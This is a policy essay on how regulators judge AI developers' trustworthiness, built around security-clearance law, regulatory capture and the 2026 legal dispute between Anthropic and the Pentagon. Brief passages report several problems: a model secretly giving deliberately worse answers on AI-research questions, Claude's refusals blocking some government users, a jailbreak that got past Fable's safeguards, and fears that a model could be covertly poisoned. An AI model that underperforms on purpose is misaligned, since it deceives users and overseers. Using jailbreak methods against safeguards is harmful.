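The best-known abuse of the system concerned the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring his clearance, citing defects in his character and his associations with Communists. It had some evidence, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the commission had known about most of this when it cleared him in 1947. Since then he had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman.

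The hearing was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see some of the documents that the other side used. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022 because of the flawed process. Officials had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 and ruled against him in 1954 on much the same facts. An adjudicator who may consider a person's whole life can nearly always find something to justify a refusal.

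Courts offer limited help to people who are refused a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some of it, and his past drinking. He lost his job and appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons. The majority held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess a prediction about who will keep secrets. It added that Congress could provide for more review.

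Lower courts still disagree about how far *Egan* goes. Later in 1988 the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims, which suggests that some challenges survive. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that *Egan* limits what judges may review but doesn't remove their power to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The court still ruled against the employee, who believed that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for a discrimination complaint.

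### The revocations of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke any security clearances held by a list of people. In the memorandum, he declared that their access was "no longer in the national interest." The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers and intelligence officers for three decades. The director of national intelligence had already announced his revocation on social media, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the list named 14 people besides Zaid, and 37 more current and former officials lost their clearances that August.

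Trump also issued orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. All four firms sued and won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Howell (2025) wrote that no president had issued such orders before. In the last of the four cases, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the earlier judges had all found "grave constitutional violations" and had blocked the orders in full.

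Zaid won a preliminary injunction in December 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Amir Ali accepted that courts may not second-guess predictions about national security, but held that they may examine how the government reached its decision. No official had assessed Zaid individually. Ali also thought the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for his choice of clients.

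The government appealed, arguing that the executive branch decides who gets access to secrets, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reports. In the law firm cases, its lawyers told the appeals court on March 2, 2026 that they would drop the cases, then changed their minds, and the court let them continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

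The federal appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' case on May 14. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026) reports that a government lawyer argued courts could not review a clearance revocation, even one based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. Paul Clement, who represented the firms, replied that the government offered "no merits defense" of the suspensions. According to The Texas Lawbook, he gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual assessment, then lost it along with everyone else at the firm.

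Two of the three judges asked whether a president could exclude people because of their race. The third, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the dispute over clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The Clearinghouse still listed Zaid's own case as ongoing in late July.

Even a complete victory might give Zaid only limited protection. Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government agreed to obey the injunction but left open revoking his clearance again for new reasons. If an adjudicator assessed him individually and gave a plausible reason under SEAD 4, *Egan* would make a second revocation much harder to challenge. Requiring a proper process would still help, because officials would have to produce reasons and evidence that may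 expose a bad motive.

But officials may continue to skip that process. *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Albert L, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall learned from a social media post in August that the Pentagon had revoked his access. It accused him of leaking secrets about the president's aircraft. A leak would be a good reason to revoke a clearance, but Kendall said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed.

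### Secrets and private businesses

The strongest reason to resolve doubts against an applicant is that the secrets belong to the government, which may choose whom to share them with. It may likewise choose its suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic. But a developer that trains a model with its own money and sells it to the public is not asking the government for access to anything.

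Mistakenly refusing a company also does more damage than mistakenly refusing a person. An agency that turns away an honest engineer can usually hire another, though the rejected engineer may lose her career. If a regulator wrongly shuts out one of five frontier developers, the public loses that company's products and the competition it provided, and the other four have less reason to criticise the regulator.

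Free speech is another difficulty. A few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's law that gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse permits for newspaper racks. The justices worried that he could punish newspapers he disliked without admitting it. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects training or releasing an AI model, but a law that let officials block a company from releasing a model because they doubted the company's character would invite the same objection.

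Some private businesses do bear the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. That burden is mostly about the drug, so even a company with an excellent reputation still needs the trials. The closest precedent for judging a company's character is in nuclear power, where federal law lets the regulator consider the character of anyone applying to run a plant. An applicant can get a formal hearing, and courts can review the decision.

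Biosecurity rules are a narrower model. Scientists in private laboratories need federal approval to handle certain dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. The FBI checks them against a list of mostly factual disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, and does not assess the whole person. Legislators could reasonably require a similar check for the few employees who can copy a frontier model's files, because one thief could cause permanent harm and the company could assign someone else to the work if an employee failed the check. Requiring the developer itself to prove its good character before training a model would be much harder to justify, particularly if courts deferred to officials as they do under *Egan*.

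## Capture, favouritism and retaliation

Judges defer to officials over security clearances because they assume the officials are trying to keep secrets safe. Officials may have other aims, and companies may influence them. Capture happens when companies win over their regulator and it serves them instead of the public. Favouritism and retaliation start with the officials, who reward a company for being friendly or punish it for being critical.

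Some of these dangers are much easier to discover than others. A developer knows when officials punish it, and can sue. When officials favour one developer, its competitors may notice. A captured regulator mainly harms the public, who may learn of it only after an accident and usually can't sue. We can therefore learn a lot about retaliation from the American court cases of 2026, but almost nothing about capture, which could still be the more common problem.

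| | Who starts it | Likely mistake | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The company | Officials overlook dangers | Perhaps nobody, until an accident |
| Favouritism | The official | One company gets easier treatment | Its competitors |
| Retaliation | The official | One company gets harsher treatment | The company itself |

### How companies win over regulators

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. This happens because a few companies care about each rule much more than the public does. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 a year each and gives the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and will pay for lobbyists to protect it, while a consumer's $1 isn't worth an afternoon spent fighting the rule. Politicians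 therefore hear mostly from the companies, which can also offer them campaign money.

Frontier AI has the features that worried Stigler. There are only a handful of developers, and a delayed release can cost one of them a lot of money, while the danger is spread across the public and hard to see. Developers also employ many of the people who understand the technology, so a regulator that wants expert advice will often have to ask the companies it regulates.

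In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled how a legislature should respond to the risk of regulatory capture. In their model, a regulator can discover a company's true costs, but Congress can't. The company profits if the regulator keeps quiet, so it offers favours, such as a well-paid job later. Congress can pay the regulator to report what it finds, or it can reduce what the company gains from the regulator's silence. Laffont and Tirole showed that Congress should reduce the company's gain, even though this makes the regulation less efficient.

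The same reasoning applies to trust judgments. In the earlier example, being trusted was worth $50 million to a developer. Suppose the developer has to disguise its favours, so that each dollar it spends is worth only 10 cents to the official. She could still gain up to $5 million by hiding a badly run test. The government would have to pay her at least that much to report it, and no civil service pays such bonuses. If being trusted saved the developer only $500,000, a reward of $50,000 would be enough. The government could lower the stakes by letting her opinion decide how often she visits the company, but not whether it may release a model. But careful developers would then gain less from a good record, and rewarding them was the point of treating companies differently.

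Laffont and Tirole assumed that a regulator can hide evidence but can't invent it. Officials who judge trustworthiness can invent evidence too. If an official reports that a company's managers seem sincere, nobody can check her impression against a document.

Other scholars thought critics had become too quick to allege capture. A company may welcome a decision that also serves the public, so its approval is weak evidence of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), wanted critics to establish what the public interest required and show that policy had moved away from it toward the industry's interest. They also wanted evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

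Developers presumably liked the cut in the maximum penalty in California's AI bill. To show that this was capture, a critic would need evidence that the higher penalty would have been better for the public and that developers' lobbying produced the cut. Legislators might have made the cut anyway to get the governor's signature.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has resident examiners at some of the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who deferred to the banks. One employee told him that they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

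Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed's team of examiners at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, her superior called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners asked Goldman about the deal, but afterwards one of them worried that their questions would sound like criticism and discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

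Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 because she wouldn't. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

The examiner who worried about sounding critical had a reasonable point, since nursing-home staff also told friendly inspectors more. But an examiner who avoids criticism to keep hearing about problems may never act on them.

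By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is good evidence of deference but weaker evidence of capture. Segarra's recordings cover one team for a few months, and she chose what to record. Neither she nor Beim showed that the banks set out to make examiners timid. The New York Fed's own habits may have made them timid, since employees who won't contradict their boss are also unlikely to confront a bank. This explanation is worrying for AI developers because evaluators could become deferential even inside a company that was not trying to influence them.

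### When companies write the rules

Checkable rules are still open to capture, because somebody has to write them. Some of Stigler's evidence concerned rules with exact numbers. In the early 1930s, railways wanted to hold back competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. A truck that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Any police officer with a scale could enforce these limits fairly, and the railways would still benefit.

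Large AI developers could gain from rules in a similar way. A law requiring a safety test that only three companies could afford would look strict while protecting those companies from smaller competitors. Like the banks that lobbied over the Basel rules, developers will have influence, because they know the most about testing. Even Dean Ball, co-author of the earlier proposal to regulate developers as whole companies, thinks developers' own safety frameworks are the best starting point for public standards.

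Still, a captured rule is easier to find than a captured official. Stigler could see the bias in the truck limits by reading them. If inspectors had stopped trucks whose drivers seemed untrustworthy, he would have needed records of thousands of stops to find a similar bias. But a captured rule can do more lasting harm, because it stays in force until the legislature changes it, while a new official may quickly reverse a lenient decision.

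Capture is therefore a weaker argument for checkable rules than it first appears. Favouritism and retaliation are stronger arguments, because it is harder for an official to single out one company when the same rule applies to everyone.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details how the relationship broke down. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous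 warfare.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI would make possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also discussed the risks of both uses in an essay and a newspaper interview.

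On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

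The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE". About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he made the designation formal under two statutes.

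Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to limit the department more than the law did and to have an "approval role" in military operations. He thought the company might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

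According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked that last complaint to the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to how the department used Claude in the operation.

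The department had a serious concern about depending on a supplier that disagreed with some of its plans, because a commander can't stop in the middle of a battle to negotiate over a model's refusal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the San Francisco court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes office chairs for the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

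### The San Francisco ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three in March. On August 27, she ruled against the government on almost every claim.

By then the government had abandoned much of Michael's technical argument. On March 17 he had sworn that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A week later Michael wrote only about the risks of updates. By the summer, the government was concerned that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and many of its other software suppliers could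 also tamper with their updates.

As Lin saw it, that left "trust" as the only reason specific to Anthropic. The government's lawyers wrote that the department "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". The evidence for this distrust was mostly that Anthropic had insisted on its terms and argued for them in public. Lin found no reason to think the company had tried to interfere with a military operation or planned to.

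To prove retaliation for speech, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin thought the insults from Trump and Hegseth, and the memo's complaints about the press, were direct evidence of a retaliatory motive. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

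She also found that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The order also criticises how officials reached their decision. Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with the company. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The statute required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He told Congress that none were available, without discussing any. The department had spent 18 months deciding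 that it could trust Anthropic with secrets, but gave the company no chance to respond before reversing that judgment.

Lin thought advance notice mattered because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about shutting off Claude. She left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose any supplier it liked, but it couldn't label Anthropic an adversary or forbid others to deal with the company.

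Lin's finding on motive is persuasive, though parts of it depend on interpretation. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took the phrase to mean public pressure, but it could also describe hard bargaining over the contract. The evidence on how harshly officials acted is clearer. A department that only wanted different contract terms did not need a government-wide ban, and in court the government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors.

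Retaliation can also discourage other companies. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions, and Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. That would be a large loss for a regulator that depends on developers to report problems and on their staff to speak frankly.

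### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Hegseth had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to decisions under that law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

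At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On September 25 they ruled for the government, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the 2018 act. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 act applies to "any person" and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow.

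On that reading, Anthropic creates a supply-chain risk whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task the department wants done. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

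The majority also had some evidence that refusals were a practical problem. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited several occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from doing what they wanted. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

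Henderson thought the other verbs in the list, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the department's next AI supplier would now have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. Kevin Frazier made a related objection in the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

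| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
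| When Anthropic had to get a hearing | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower one. Their explanations of why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. But the government had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She inferred that accepting the term would not have protected the company, and if so, the refusal can't be the whole explanation.

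The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors as well as a designation, and those measures went far beyond the contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, and the refusal is a more plausible reason for that.

The D.C. Circuit's decision complicates the argument that rules that ignore motives protect companies from hostile officials. Under the majority's reading, officials don't have to judge Anthropic's good faith. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition could cover all of them, and the defense secretary would then decide which ones to exclude. As with the law on websites' terms of service, a rule that nearly everyone breaks gives an official as much freedom to punish critics as a vague test of trustworthiness would,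 without requiring the official to explain why a company seems untrustworthy.

A narrower test of bad faith can protect a company. Section 3252 required evidence that an adversary might commit sabotage. Lin was willing to examine the government's reasons, and the government lost largely because it had no such evidence. But even written criteria may help little if courts won't examine the reasons behind a decision, as the *Egan* decision on security clearances shows.

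### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

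The government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. It had already appealed against her temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic has won the broader case for now, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems under the 2018 act.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

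While both lawsuits were under way, the government acted against Anthropic's newest models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with strict safeguards against misuse. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that officials learned a few days later of a jailbreak, a way to get around some of the safeguards. By his account, they demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, and it didn't.

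The government then imposed export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. These controls barred anyone who was not a "U.S. person" from using Fable or Mythos, wherever they were. Anthropic had no way to check its users' status, so it took both models offline for everyone. By some accounts it also stopped using them internally, because some of its employees are foreigners.

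Ball admits that many of the facts are unclear, including how serious the jailbreak was, which officials made the demand and why Anthropic refused. He also had ties to both companies involved. He had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In his next essay, *What Should Be Done*, published on Hyperdimensional later in June, he disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and wrote that it also seemed to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

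Anthropic had no published list of conditions to meet before its models could return. Ball thought the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, and so would refuse any developer that asked. The restrictions kept Anthropic's best models from the public only temporarily, since by November people could use a successor that the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

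### Hostility, security or no standard

Officials had reasons to dislike Anthropic, which was suing the government and supporting Democratic candidates. Ball describes it as a political enemy of the administration, partly by its own choice. Officials also seemed to treat a comparable OpenAI model more generously. David Sacks, the president's former chief AI adviser, thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. When Anthropic first announced Mythos, he had suggested that the company tended to exaggerate dangers.

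The limits on GPT-5.6 make it unlikely that hostility to Anthropic explains everything. OpenAI had much better relations with the government and had announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If officials only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they had no reason to hold back its main competitor, which could have gained customers while Fable was offline.

But the government did not treat the two companies equally. It asked OpenAI to limit a release, but legally compelled Anthropic to withdraw models already in use. OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its willingness could also explain the milder treatment, since officials responding to conduct would be tougher on a company that refused a request. To tell whether officials were responding to conduct or retaliating, an outsider would need to know exactly what they asked each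 company to do and how dangerous they thought each model was.

Officials may well have had a real security concern. Ball considers the administration's worries about catastrophic risk legitimate, and Michael had argued that AI's cyber dangers would soon extend beyond Mythos to other companies' models. That concern would explain why GPT-5.6 came next, but it doesn't explain the choice of export controls very well. An American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so restricting foreigners did little to address the danger, unless officials expected the restriction to take the models offline for everybody.

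The security explanation also fits badly with Executive Order 14409, which the president had just signed. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing, and even its voluntary testing was not due to begin until July. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before giving it to anyone outside the company. Under the published policy, it had good reason to think it could release Fable. Ball still thought it should have been more careful, given its quarrels with the administration. That is probably good practical advice, but it means that a company's relations with officials mattered more than the published policy.

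The lack of a published standard seems to explain the most, including the sudden change from a voluntary programme to a worldwide ban and the treatment of both companies. Officials faced a new danger with little technical knowledge and no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. Ball reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, lost its new head within days, and that its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of this period.

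Hostility could still have influenced the result, because officials with no standard to apply are likely to fall back on what they already think of a company. Ball suspects this happened with the jailbreak. He thinks elected officials can judge some disputes, such as whether it is fair for a model to give deliberately worse answers without telling the user. Fable at first did this for some questions about AI research, and Anthropic quickly reversed it after complaints. Comparing one jailbreak with others is a technical question, which Ball would leave to specialists. When the Food and Drug Administration refuses a medicine, it must choose from reasons Congress has specified and explain them in writing, and the company can appeal.

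Without such a procedure, officials who act for good reasons can't prove it, and developers have a strong incentive to please them. Ball estimates that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. He expected Anthropic and the government to settle their dispute with what Washington calls "a deal". A developer negotiating for an approval worth billions might offer better safeguards, but it might also offer political support or stop criticising the government. If officials approved the release in exchange for support or silence, that would be favouritism, and outsiders could easily mistake it for a safety decision.

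Restrictions like those on GPT-5.6 extend this problem to customers. If only about 100 companies may use the best model, officials decide which companies gain an advantage over their competitors. Ball fears that the list would consist mostly of already powerful organisations, including the government itself. The executive order does not define "trusted partners", so a company left off the list would struggle to show that it deserved a place.

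## Ways to limit a regulator's judgment of trust

Officials had no published standard when they restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, so outsiders could not tell whether the restrictions were meant to protect the public or settle a quarrel. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty without forbidding officials to use judgment, by limiting what a trust judgment affects, what evidence it can be based on, who makes it and how long it lasts.

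### A floor under every developer

A law can set duties that every developer must meet, no matter how much officials trust them. In the earlier example of 100 developers, officials trusted 76, including 12 insincere companies that had learned to imitate sincere ones. If trusted developers could skip the biological-weapons test, those 12 could release untested models. Under a law that requires the test of everyone, officials who misjudge the 12 may still visit them too rarely, but the companies have to run the test.

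A minimum test that officials can't waive protects the public from regulatory capture and favouritism. But a hostile official can still demand more than the minimum from a company, so the law also needs to limit officials' power, for example by capping how long they can delay a release without a court's approval.

Minimum standards also go out of date, so under ARI's blueprint a federal regulator would update them in regular cycles, drawing on developers' best practices and independent research. The statute would list five risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The regulator could add new risks but could not remove any of these five on its own. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science had improved, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. Whether two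 tests give the same margin is a matter of judgment, so a captured regulator could approve a weaker test by calling it equivalent.

### Listed conduct

A law can also restrict trust judgments to conduct on a published list, with documentary evidence required for each item. For AI developers, the list might include late incident reports, false statements to the regulator, retaliation against employees, and failure to fix faults by a deadline. An official could not consider the company's politics, its lawsuits against the government, or how its chief executive came across in a meeting. This removes the easiest excuses for favouritism and retaliation by officials.

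A list of factors may not limit a regulator's judgment if it ends with a catch-all. California's SB 813, a bill on AI auditors, would have a state commission decide when to suspend an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists five factors the commission would have to consider. Four are fairly concrete: breaches of standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and missing documentation. The fifth is any conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the auditor, which could cover almost anything.

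Drafters can have good reason to add a catch-all item to a list of misconduct, since nobody can foresee every kind. A compromise would let officials inspect a company because of unlisted conduct but let only listed conduct affect a penalty.

### Inspections but not permission

A law could let a company's record affect how often inspectors visit, but never whether the company may train or release a model, since weak evidence is good enough for choosing whom to inspect. A company would then gain much less from being trusted, so it would have less reason to fake good faith or try to win over the official who assesses it.

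Inspectors should still visit every company a minimum number of times, but a hostile official could use inspections as punishment. If a full inspection occupies 20 engineers for two weeks, ordering one every month would take up nearly half of their working time. The law could cap routine visits and allow extra ones only after a specific event. In ARI's blueprint, an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can prompt an extra examination.

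### Reasons, appeals and separate roles

If officials must give notice and written reasons, a company can correct their mistakes before they act, a chance the Pentagon never gave Anthropic. A judge can also check written reasons against the evidence, though they help little where courts defer to officials, as with security clearances. But hearings take time, and a dangerous model might stay in use until they end.

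Appeals do little about capture, because a developer will sue if officials wrongly block its model, but usually nobody can sue if officials wrongly allow one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. Legislators could partly correct this imbalance by requiring officials to publish their reasons when they close an investigation or overrule staff who wanted to act.

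Another safeguard is to separate the person who assesses a company from the person who decides what to do about it. In formal hearings at federal agencies, staff who investigated a case generally may not help decide it. At the Pentagon, by contrast, the official negotiating with Anthropic also wrote the risk assessment of the company. The separation is stronger in American air safety, where the two jobs belong to different agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to adopt them. The board can criticise the FAA because it doesn't answer to that agency.

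An independent assessor could publish whether an AI model had passed a safety test. An official who wanted to allow the release of a model that had failed would then have to explain why, and one who blocked a model out of spite would be embarrassed if it had passed. Separating the assessor from the official means little if one politician can dismiss both.

### Expiry and review

Bank ratings became much less useful after about two quarters, and AI developers change faster than banks. A law could make any favourable judgment lapse after six months, or sooner if the chief executive leaves or a safety committee loses its powers. Officials would have to reassess even a company they liked. An unfavourable judgment should lapse too, because otherwise a developer would gain nothing by reforming.

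Legislators can also put an end date on the regulator's powers. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part before then. A captured or abusive system would then end even if Congress lacked the votes to repeal it. But Congress can also let a useful law lapse through neglect. In July 2023 it let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire, and inspectors could no longer enforce security standards at more than 3,000 sites.

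### A new model called an update

Suppose a law requires a six-week outside assessment before a developer releases a new model, but not before it releases an update. A developer has spent a year on what its engineers call Model 5. Shortly before the launch, its lawyers rename it Model 4.9 and describe it as an update. The model is much better than Model 4 at planning laboratory experiments, including dangerous ones.

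A checkable rule might require an assessment when further training takes more than 10 percent of the computing used to train the original model. This developer used 8 percent, so it may release Model 4.9 at once. Another developer that used 15 percent to improve its model's Portuguese would have to wait six weeks for no good reason.

A standard might require an assessment of any model that is "substantially more capable" than the last, whatever the model is called and however much computing went into it. A fair official who compared the two models' biology skills and found the new one substantially better would order the assessment. She could be wrong, but her decision would rest on a claim about the model that another expert could check.

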